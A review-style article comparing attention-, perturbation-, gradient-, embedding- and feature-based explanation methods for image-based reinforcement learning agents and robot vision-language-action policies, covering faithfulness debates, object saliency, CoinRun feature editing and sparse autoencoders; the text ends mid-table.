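# Attention-based explanations of vision models and reinforcement learning agents, compared with feature-, embedding-, perturbation- and gradient-based methods

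## What it means to explain a decision made from an image

Neural networks play video games from the screen, steer simulated cars and move robot arms from camera images. They turn pixels into actions through a very large number of multiplications, and a person who inspects the numbers cannot see which part of the picture mattered. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research that tries to make the behaviour of such systems understandable to people. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods for image-based systems into embedding-based, gradient-based, perturbation-based and attention-based ones, and sets apart an older group that needs hand-crafted features. Attention-based methods have a special claim to explain a network's decisions because attention weights set how much each part of the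 input counts inside the network, but researchers have long disagreed about whether that makes the weights good explanations.

A robot that handles glassware may succeed in training because it locates the glass, or because it relies on a support fixture or lighting condition that happened to correlate with the glass's position. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) points out that a success rate cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference may only show later, when the robot drops or crushes an object.

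### From pixels to actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, over and over. Each action helps to determine the next state. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects as much reward as possible in the long run, and the usual measure of the long run is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

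$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a point received a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point received immediately.

The policy π(a|s) maps a state s to a probability for each action a. The state value V(s) estimates the expected return from state s under the policy, and the Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

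The standard example of an agent that works from images comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). The agent was trained on seven Atari 2600 games, using only the screen, the changes in score and a signal when the game ended. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going, so the agent receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images and stacked. Movement then appears as differences between the stacked frames. Two convolutional layers slide small filters over the stack, a layer of 256 units combines the results, and the final layer outputs one Q-value per action (there are between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game). During play, the agent mostly takes the action with the largest Q-value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still prints a slightly larger version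 of this design as a teaching example.

Other agents output action probabilities directly, and many learn a policy and a value function together. Newer agents often use a transformer, a network built around attention. Evo-1, the robot policy that Agrawal and colleagues study, turns each camera image into 256 tokens, each a list of numbers that represents one patch of the image. It adds tokens for a written instruction and one token for the position of the robot's body. A second part of the model then uses attention to draw on all these tokens and generates a sequence of movements. Models of this type are called vision-language-action models.

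### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Most of these explanation methods were developed for image classifiers, networks that map a picture to a label such as "dog". Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) observe in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the procedures barely change when the network is an agent. For an agent, the hard parts are deciding what to explain and interpreting the result.

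For a classifier, the obvious number to explain is the score of the class it picked, but an agent has several numbers that could be explained. For the game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Atrey and colleagues draw maps that mark in blue what mattered to the choice of action and in red what mattered to the estimate of future reward. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates behaviour (which action the agent takes), outcomes (the reward that follows) and predictions (estimates of that reward). Outcomes and predictions are easy to confuse, but they can differ. When an agent overestimates its future reward, whatever in the image explains the estimate may not explain the result. Earlier work with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, often left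 it unclear which of the three it was explaining, and Beechey and colleagues show that it did not explain outcomes.

For robots, choosing which number to explain takes some thought. Shi and colleagues object that popular explainers for classifiers depend on class information and so do not carry over directly to tasks with continuous actions. The objection is fair, though the gap is small. In a game, the Q-value or probability of one action can replace the class score. For a robot arm, someone has to construct a number, and Agrawal and colleagues use the sum of the squared outputs of the part that generates movements. Their maps therefore show roughly what the size of that output depends on, which is close to, but not quite the same as, why the arm went left.

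Decisions also come in sequence, and each one changes what the agent sees next, so an accurate map of a single frame can still leave most of the run unexplained. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested a robot policy on 30 simulated manipulation tasks and divided a successful run of each into phases. They then reran each task many times, replacing various combinations of inputs (camera views, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position) with uninformative values during chosen phases and letting the robot continue from the resulting state. They used the changes in success rate to estimate how much each kind of input contributed in each phase. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the kind of input that mattered most changed from one phase to another. After a disruption, later inputs could also help the robot complete the task without bringing the arm back to its original path.

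An agent's decisions are harder to check against a right answer than a classifier's. A classifier's training images have labels, so a person can check whether the map for "dog" highlights the dog. An agent has only its reward, which in the games that Mnih and colleagues used may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. No frame of Pong is labelled with a correct move, and often several moves would work.

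### Faithful and plausible explanations

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a model's output. Most methods for producing one are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. A built-in method instead takes the explanation from a part that the designers included in the model before training, such as an attention layer. Shi and colleagues consider this a drawback of attention, because one cannot add a layer to an agent that has already been trained. Their objection is weaker for a policy like Evo-1, which already has attention layers.

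Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise against trusting a built-in explanation just because it seems to come from the model itself. They argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other, and give the example of attention, which people took to be interpretable before others cast doubt on it. They distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person regardless of what the model used.

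One of their thought experiments shows that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. An explainer for a text model highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who work with this explainer would make better decisions, because the punctuation would warn them of errors, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Success with users is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Neither is human approval of the explanation, because anyone who could judge what the model did would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-made labels on similar grounds, since labels bring in human ideas about what the model should have done. If they are right, the lack of such labels for agents matters less than it first appears.

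In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained four-frame convolutional agents to play Pong. Importance maps for these agents highlighted their own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which are what a sensible player would watch. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it play as before, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and the vertical positions of the two correlate above 99%, so an agent can do well by following that paddle and mostly ignoring the ball.

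Delfosse and colleagues conclude that this calls the faithfulness of such maps into question. A milder reading seems to fit better, since the maps did mark the opponent and so correctly showed where the important pixels were. They misled because a viewer who sees three highlighted objects assumes a role for each (a ball to hit, a paddle to hit it with, an opponent to beat), and that explanation of the agent's behavior was false. Early papers seldom tested such explanations. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers, all based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for 3 of them.

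There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. A common proxy is to erase the parts that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Work on agents partly separates faithfulness from other qualities of an explanation. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), on agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, scores each map separately for faithfulness to the chosen action and for semantic alignment, but also merges the two into an overall score. This is a little unfortunate, because a map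 that correctly showed an agent relying on the wrong object would presumably score lower for it.

### Three things called attention

Inside a neural network, attention is a way of computing a weighted sum. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, describe it with three kinds of vector. The position that gathers information has a query. Every position that can supply information has a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score, and the network divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Finally the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of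 three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Suppose a query is compared with three keys and the scores after division by √d are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by the total, giving weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of the vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries a typical score before division is about 8 in size. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting gradients, the signals by which the network learns, would become extremely small.

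A transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original model), so even one layer produces several sets of weights. An attention map shows such weights over the image. In Evo-1, the weights that link one movement token to the 256 tokens of a camera image can be arranged back into a 16-by-16 grid.

Many authors use the word "attention" more loosely, for any saliency map. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that people often treat a saliency map as the agent's "attention map", and they do the same with maps they make by blurring parts of the screen. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) uses a saliency map to conclude that a Pong agent "attends to" little besides its own paddle. Shi and colleagues get their "attention masks" from a separate network that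 they train after the agent is finished. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow an agent's "attention" through training by tracing relevance scores backwards from its output. These uses require no attention layer, but they do require choosing a saliency method. As Beylier and colleagues acknowledge, the methods can disagree, and there is no ground truth to show which is right.

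The third and oldest use concerns people. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the ability to control limited computational resources flexibly, and adds that the link between biological attention and the tool in neural networks is not always clear. The definition suits a human player, who can look sharply at only a small part of the screen, but it fits a convolutional network poorly, because the network processes every pixel of its input at every step and so has no limited resource to allocate. Guo and colleagues measure human attention using eye-tracking records of people playing Atari games, and caution that gaze shows only overt attention. A player can keep an object in mind without looking at it, so an object that draws no gaze may still matter.

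"The agent attends to the ball" can thus refer to a large softmax weight, a high score from a saliency method, or a resemblance to where a person looked, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### A three-patch agent

With a real agent nobody knows for certain what the network used, which makes it hard to see where an explanation goes wrong. A made-up agent avoids the problem. It sees three patches, each reduced to a single brightness between 0 and 1: the ball at b = 0.8, the paddle at p = 0.6 and the score display at s = 0.9. Its preference for the action "move right" is

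$$f = 4\min(b,\, 0.5) + p + 0s = 2 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.6$$

The ball's brightness has a weight of four, but any brightness above 0.5 adds nothing. The paddle's brightness has a weight of one. The score display is the brightest of the three but has no influence. Amidar, a real maze game, also displays a score, which Atrey and colleagues found was often as salient as the figure that the agent steers.

A faithful explanation of f = 2.6 has to assign no credit to the score display. It is less obvious how much credit the ball should get when it is already brighter than necessary.

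## How Shi et al. sort the methods, and how others do

Shi and colleagues sort methods into four families by how they identify what influenced a model's output. The classification is background for their own method, so they raise an objection to each family that their method is meant to avoid. Some of these objections concern what a method can show, while others concern only how convenient it is or who can understand the result.

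### The four families and the case against each

Embedding-based methods map the agent's states. An inner layer of the network represents each screen as a long list of numbers, and an algorithm called t-SNE places these lists as points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Researchers then colour the points by a hand-picked property of the game. Other versions learn a map on which the distance between two states is related to the probability of moving from one to the other. Shi and colleagues object that clusters and transition statistics mean little to anyone without a background in machine learning. That is probably true, but an engineer debugging an agent has that background. A t-SNE map also gives no score to any part of an image, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to know which parts mattered.

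Gradient-based methods do give such scores. They send a signal backwards through the network, once or a few times, to find the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The prototype is the Jacobian saliency map, which uses the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel. Shi and colleagues treat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation as modifications of it. They grant that Jacobian maps are quick to compute and have a clear meaning, but object, following *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, that a "change of manifold" can make the maps hard to interpret. The frames that a game can produce (the manifold) are a tiny share of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a derivative may describe the response to changes that never occur in play.

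Perturbation-based methods alter or hide part of the image and measure how much the output changes. The simplest version covers a region with a grey square, but the network may react to the square itself. Blurring the region adds no foreign object, but Shi and colleagues complain that a blur fails to capture the shapes of things, so the maps are coarse. RISE, a later method, hides random parts of the image many times. Shi and colleagues also include Shapley values in this category, along with LIME and Kernel-SHAP, which they describe as approximations for when the exact calculation would take too long.

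The manifold objection also seems to apply to perturbation-based methods. Atrey and colleagues point out that recolouring, greying and blurring produce images that the game would not render, and that the network's response to such images may not be well defined. Multiplying the image by a mask, as Shi and colleagues' method does, has the same problem. The objection therefore distinguishes gradient-based methods from the alternatives less than Shi and colleagues suggest.

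Attention-based methods get their maps from a part of the agent itself. In one design, self-attention modules inside the policy network learn to concentrate on the relevant areas. In another, the agent queries its view of the scene step by step through keys and values. In a smaller body of work, researchers record where people look while playing Atari games and train an agent to imitate them, but Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to collect such data for every new task. Their main objection to attention concerns agents that are already trained.

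Bekkemoen (2023) reviewed 189 studies in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* and found that agents modified for explainability often perform as well as ordinary ones or better, at least with the training algorithms that the studies tried. Attention maps also take little extra computation, because the agent produces them as it runs. These are decent reasons to build attention into an agent if a team is about to train a new one anyway. Bekkemoen also raises a problem that Shi and colleagues do not discuss. Most attention maps show where the agent attends but not what it responds to there, so a bright patch on a car could be a response to the car, its colour or its edges. Saliency maps from gradients and perturbations have the same problem.

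Shi and colleagues' case against attention did not include the objection that the weights might misrepresent the decision, but they came closer to it a year later. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that attention and causality are different concepts. Attention finds information that is salient to a decision, while causality is the relation between a cause and its effect. The paper also drops embedding from the list of established families, leaving three, and adds objections to gradient- and perturbation-based methods. Gradient maps depend on how the network behaves around a few points, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial attacks (small, deliberately chosen changes to the input). Both gradients and perturbations usually explain a single action, when the behaviour of interest may span many steps.

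In their 2021 paper, Shi and colleagues also dispute Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to explore rather than explain. They object that the tests behind this advice do not work for recurrent agents (agents with a memory of earlier frames) and emphasise agreement with human inspection over what the model relied on. The second objection is partly right. Atrey and colleagues did test human readings of the maps, but those readings are what people usually take away from a map.

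### What "feature-based" means

The closest thing to a "feature-based" family in Shi and colleagues' review is an older group of methods, which they discuss separately from the four families as explanations of traditional agents. These methods need a state made of high-level, often hand-crafted quantities, such as a speed or a distance. Some give explanations in words or logic and assume that a complete model of the task is available, including the probability of each next state and the reward for each action. Others analyse records of the agent's runs.

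Shi and colleagues consider all this impractical for agents that work from images. An explanation like "it braked because the distance fell below ten metres" needs a distance, and a camera supplies only pixels. They mention decision trees, which lead to an action through a series of tests, in the same part of the review. A tree of reasonable size is hard to construct for images if its tests have to make sense to a person, which a test such as "pixel 3,071 is brighter than 0.4" does not.

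Other authors use "feature-based" much more broadly. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to any method that scores the effect of individual input features on a model's output, and they give "feature importance", "feature relevance" and "attribution-based" as synonyms. They divide these methods into two main kinds, perturbation-based and backpropagation-based, and place gradient methods in the second. In this sense, comparing feature-based with gradient-based methods would mean comparing a category with one of its own subcategories.

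Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further still. Their "feature-level" methods include t-SNE maps, perturbation, gradients and attention, which is to say all four of Shi and colleagues' families. This makes sense within their scheme, because they contrast features with other things that one might point to in an explanation:

- the critical steps in a run (state-level)
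- the training data that shaped the policy (dataset-level)
- the policy model itself, when its design makes it understandable (model-level)

The title of Shi and colleagues' 2020 paper adds to the confusion by using "interpretable features" to mean the regions of the image that their mask highlights. Feature-based methods are a separate category alongside the four families only if the term is used narrowly, for methods that start from quantities that already have names.

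Even in the narrow sense, the categories overlap. The colours on a t-SNE map often come from hand-crafted features. Object saliency, which Atrey and colleagues list as a separate type, uses stored templates to recognise objects on the screen, then hides one and measures the change in the Q-values. The objects are named in advance, as in the older group, but the score comes from a perturbation.

### One mask, several labels

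Shi and colleagues' criterion works well when a method gets its scores in only one way, but their own method uses more than one. They present the network that makes their attention masks as a continuation of perturbation methods that use gradient descent to search for the best mask. One could therefore defend calling their method attention-based, perturbation-based or gradient-based.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the four families and add a fifth, "supervision-based", for this mask and its 2021 successor. The name refers to the training, which uses the agent's original action as the target for its action on the masked image. Yang and colleagues also argue that, although they are sorted separately, the gradient, perturbation and supervision families all explain the agent's action and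 not the reward it was trying to get.

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sort explanations first by what they are about: the features behind a single action, the training process and the task, or the agent's long-term behaviour. For saliency maps they adopt the four types of Atrey and colleagues (gradient, perturbation, object and attention), and they put Shi and colleagues' mask under attention. Bekkemoen criticises their scheme for mixing different kinds of explanation. One subcategory contains explanations in words, maps that need a special architecture and maps that work for any trained agent. Bekkemoen sorts first by whether the agent was modified before training to make it explainable. Feature importance therefore appears under both built-in and post-hoc methods, and the mask belongs with the post-hoc ones.

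The most recent of these surveys, Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has the same title as Milani and colleagues' survey. It covers more than 250 papers and sorts methods first by what they explain (the whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Maps of states go under the whole policy because they give an overview of the agent's behaviour. Saliency maps go under single actions and are grouped by whether they are produced with attention, perturbation or gradients. Shi and colleagues' mask is again under attention.

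Relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels, has moved around in a similar way.

| Scheme | First sorts by | Shi and colleagues' mask | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (2020) | How the method works | Extension of perturbation | Gradient |
| Milani and colleagues (2022) | What the explanation is about | Attention | Gradient |
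| Yang and colleagues (2023) | How the method works | Supervision | Gradient |
| Bekkemoen (2023) | Whether someone modified the agent for explainability | Post-hoc feature importance | Post-hoc feature importance |
| Saulières (2026) | What the explanation is about | Attention | Attention |

The last entry, a relevance propagation method, is hard to defend. Saulières acknowledges that it needs no additional module or special architecture, but classifies it as attention because it generates a saliency map, as attention mechanisms do. By that reasoning, every method in the saliency group would count as attention. He warns that "attention map" can mean any saliency map in that part of the survey, and this loose usage probably influenced his classification.

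The labels matter because people attach both objections and credentials to them. The standard objection to attention is that it requires rebuilding the agent, but Shi and colleagues designed their mask for finished agents. The standard argument for attention, that the weights take part in the decision, doesn't apply to the mask either, because in normal play the agent chooses its actions without it. When judging how far to trust a map, knowing whether its numbers helped to compute the action is more useful than knowing which family a survey has put it in.

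### How common attention-based methods are

Saulières lists 32 works that explain agents with saliency maps: 15 with attention, 10 with perturbation and 7 with gradients. Yang and colleagues, on the other hand, write that attention-based and embedding-based methods are "less commonly used". The two statements look contradictory, but Yang and colleagues are talking only about post-hoc explanation. Most of the 15 works in Saulières's list build attention into the agent from the start. (The reason that Yang and colleagues give is loosely worded, though. They write that attention-based methods function only during training. Designers do have to add the layer before training, but it goes on producing weights whenever the agent acts.)

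Bekkemoen's figures fit this reading. Of the studies of feature importance, 16 modify the agent and 25 explain a finished one. The larger group also includes work beyond images, such as applying Shapley values to agents that control traffic signals and cranes.

Attention's lead in Saulières's list is also smaller than it looks. Three of the 15 attention works put no attention module into the agent: Shi and colleagues' mask, Yang and colleagues' mask, and relevance propagation. Two more apply attention to inputs that are not images, such as the position and velocity of a simulated body. Without these five, attention and perturbation are tied at 10 works each. The gradient group also includes a method that works much like Grad-CAM but, as Saulières notes, uses no gradients. Because saliency maps are popular, he does not try to cover them exhaustively, so differences of a few papers mean little.

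Saulières puts Shapley values and LIME in a separate group of model-agnostic methods, with 13 works that use SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and 3 that use LIME. Shi and colleagues would count both as perturbation methods, which would put perturbation well ahead of attention across reinforcement learning as a whole. The change would be much smaller for agents that work from images, because many of the SHAP and LIME works deal with systems such as heating and power grids, where the state is a table of numbers.

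The counts in the smaller survey by Milani and colleagues depend just as much on the labels. The survey sorts 13 works on saliency maps into 5 for attention, 3 for gradients, 3 for objects and 2 for perturbation. If we leave out Shi and colleagues' mask and count objects as perturbation, as Saulières does, attention drops to 4 and perturbation rises to 5.

These figures all count publications, and a method can appear in many papers without anyone relying on it to understand an agent. The 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected are a closer measure of use. Of these, 21 relied on Jacobian maps, 11 on perturbation, 9 on attention and 5 on object saliency. Attention-based maps were very new then, so their share has probably grown.

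## Feature-based methods: named quantities, objects and learned features

A saliency map assigns scores to locations in an image. Feature-based methods, in the narrow sense, assign them to named quantities or objects, such as a speed or a ghost. In a newer branch, researchers look for features that a network learned during training and then name them.

### Policies over named variables

Suppose a Pong agent receives three numbers instead of the screen: the heights of the ball, its own paddle and the opponent's paddle. Its policy can then be short enough to read. It might be a rule ("if the ball is above the paddle, move up") or a score that adds up weighted quantities:

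$$\text{preference for up} = 0.2\,(\text{ball} - \text{own}) + 3\,(\text{opponent} - \text{own})$$

If the ball is 10 pixels above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is 8 pixels above it, the ball term contributes 2 and the opponent term contributes 24. These values make it easy to see that the agent mostly follows the opponent. The image-based Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained did the same, but this was hard to spot in importance maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles.

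A policy like this is its own explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful. It does have to stay small, because a person cannot follow a rule list with thousands of branches. (For a formula too tangled to read, Shapley values can still divide the credit among the variables.)

These methods don't work directly on pixels, because the ball's height is not a pixel value. A detector could turn the screen into heights and speeds, but the readable rules would then explain only what happens after the detector.

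Researchers can also look for a named quantity inside the network using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict that quantity from a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs). Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used probes on five vision-language-action models to predict what type of instruction the robot had received, such as correct, empty or negated. Probes on the late layers were right more than 99% of the time. Yet when the researchers told one of these models, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the policy uses it.

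### Removing one object at a time

Object saliency needs names for the things on the screen but not for the quantities behind them. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, compute it in four steps:

1. Slide a small stored picture of each kind of object (a template) across the screen, and mark the places where it matches.
2. Run the network on the screen *s* and record the Q-value of the action *a* that the agent chooses.
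3. Paint over one object in the background colour to get an altered screen *s*ₒ, and run the network again.
4. Subtract the second Q-value from the first:

$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

They repeat the last two steps for every object. A positive *w* marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the reward the agent expects, and a negative *w* marks a "bad" one. Iyer and colleagues count 2*k* runs of the network for *k* objects, though *k* + 1 should be enough, since the original screen needs only one run. They also trained agents that receive the detected objects as extra image layers, but the saliency calculation does not require this.

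In the three-patch agent, with a black background, removing the ball lowers the output from 2.6 to 0.6, so the ball scores 2.0. The paddle scores 0.6 and the score display scores 0. These scores depend on the background that replaces the removed object. With a grey background of brightness 0.5, the ball would score 0, because the agent responds to a grey patch exactly as it does to the ball.

The detector picks out objects that people recognise. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pixel-level gradient map that Iyer and colleagues show for comparison is diffuse, while the object map shades individual pellets and ghosts. In the thesis *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Sundar (2018) generated rule-based text descriptions from such object maps, which is difficult to do from a diffuse pixel map.

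However, a detector finds only the objects on its list. Without a template for the score display in Amidar, object saliency could never reveal that an agent relies on it. The Ms. Pac-Man maps also omit walls, although walls determine which moves are possible. An object that changes its appearance needs several templates. Two interchangeable pellets may each get a saliency of zero, because removing one leaves the other.

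The score *w* also doesn't show whether an object affects the agent's choice, because it measures only the object's effect on the value of the chosen action. If a pellet adds ten points to the Q-values of all four directions, it scores ten, but the agent would make the same move without it. Computing *w* for the second-best action as well and comparing the two scores would separate objects that affect the choice from those that don't.

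Iyer and colleagues tested the object maps on 40 people. When asked whether a set of maps belonged to a video clip they had just watched, participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When predicting the agent's next move, the group that saw object maps scored 58.0% and the group that saw ordinary screenshots scored 56.5%, but the difference was not significant. The maps did help in a few situations. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down.

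### Finding out what a unit responds to

A network trained on images forms features that nobody listed in advance. Feature visualization is a way of finding out what one of its units responds to. Starting from random noise, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the image in whatever direction raises the unit's activation *a*ⱼ, and so searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, a_j(x)$$

For a classifier trained on photographs, the result is often a recognisable texture or object part, which a person then has to name.

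Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names units using a dataset of images with outlines of concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". For each unit, the method marks the regions where the activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the outlines of every concept. It measures agreement as the area where the two overlap divided by the area they cover together. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps cover 120 and 60 pixels belong to both, the agreement is 60/160, or 0.375. The method gives the unit the name of the concept with the highest agreement, if that agreement exceeds 0.04, a low threshold. Nobody has to name each unit by eye, but the method can find only concepts that someone has already outlined, and few collections of game screens or robot footage have such outlines.

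### Reading and editing a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of this kind on a game-playing agent. The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which it runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. It sees one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time and has no memory, so the researchers had the game draw the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner. The agent fails about one level in 200.

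Beyond the first layer, feature visualization produced featureless clouds of colour, and nothing the researchers tried made a noticeable difference. They suspect that the agent recognises objects by small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the narrow range of images in the game, but feature visualization searches through all possible images, where the network's response is unpredictable.

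The researchers instead collected the activations of the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, at every position in a few thousand real frames. Non-negative matrix factorization, a technique that approximates a large table by combining a few patterns with no negative entries, reduced the 32 channels to a smaller number of directions. For each direction, the researchers looked at the image patches that produced the strongest response and wrote a label by hand. Some labels were definite ("coin", "buzzsaw obstacle"), but one was "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?". Even a definite label could be incomplete, since the coin feature also responded to the grey square that shows horizontal speed when the square turned white.

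A feature may be active without affecting anything, so the next step was attribution. If *A*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations and *F* for the rest of the network, which turns them into the value estimate, the attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the value estimate's sensitivity to the activations as they grow from zero to their actual size, and ⊙ multiplies each average by its activation. The scores add up to the value estimate minus what it would be with all activations at zero. Applying the factorization to these scores rather than to the raw activations usually picked out more relevant features. The resulting display colours each region by feature and separates "good news", which raises the estimate, from "bad news", which lowers it.

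To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If *v* is the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle", multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^T}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever lies along *v* and leaves everything else unchanged. If the label is right, the edited agent should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

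| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit confirmed the feature's interpretation very clearly. The other edit also raised failures from right-moving enemies eightfold, which may be because enemies can turn around. But neither feature fully explains how the agent detects these hazards. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display did not reveal.

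Attribution can also be ambiguous. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every training level, so a network could base the same value estimate on either. Agents trained on these levels tend to run to the end even when the coin is elsewhere. A correctly labelled coin detector that raises the value estimate is therefore weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the coin.

### Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

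Large models have many more features than CoinRun's eight or sixteen, and they tend to spread each one over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It takes an activation vector *x* from one layer, converts it into a list of feature strengths *z*, keeps only the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions *d*ⱼ:

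$$\hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark based on a large user study and found that these features are much more likely than ordinary units to stand for a single concept. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervening in the model, much as the CoinRun study did.

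In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two robot policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They inspected 120 randomly chosen features and could match 95 of them to a recognisable event or visual state. However, a feature that responds to a single training scene also counts as recognisable, so the high match rate doesn't show that the features are general. A classifier based on 30 hand-labelled examples classified 98.4% of the features in one layer of π0.5 as "memorized" when the model had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. For DROID, a much more varied collection of real robot recordings, the figure was 94.9%. The classifier probably mislabelled some rare but general features as memorized, so the comparison between datasets is more informative than either number.

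To test a feature, Swann and colleagues added its direction to the model's activations while the robot worked. One feature was normally active when the gripper was above an object, and adding it made the arm hover there without picking the object up. Another was active while the robot carried something, and adding it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Each demonstration covers only three simulated tasks and doesn't include success rates. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect when used for steering.

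Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, provide the missing numbers for a cruder intervention, setting one feature to zero. They chose features whose activity changed at recurring moments in the robot's motion, such as a grasp or a release, and compared them with randomly chosen active features. The figures are success rates in LIBERO:

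| Where the feature was | No edit | Event-related feature at zero | Random feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part (four layers) | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
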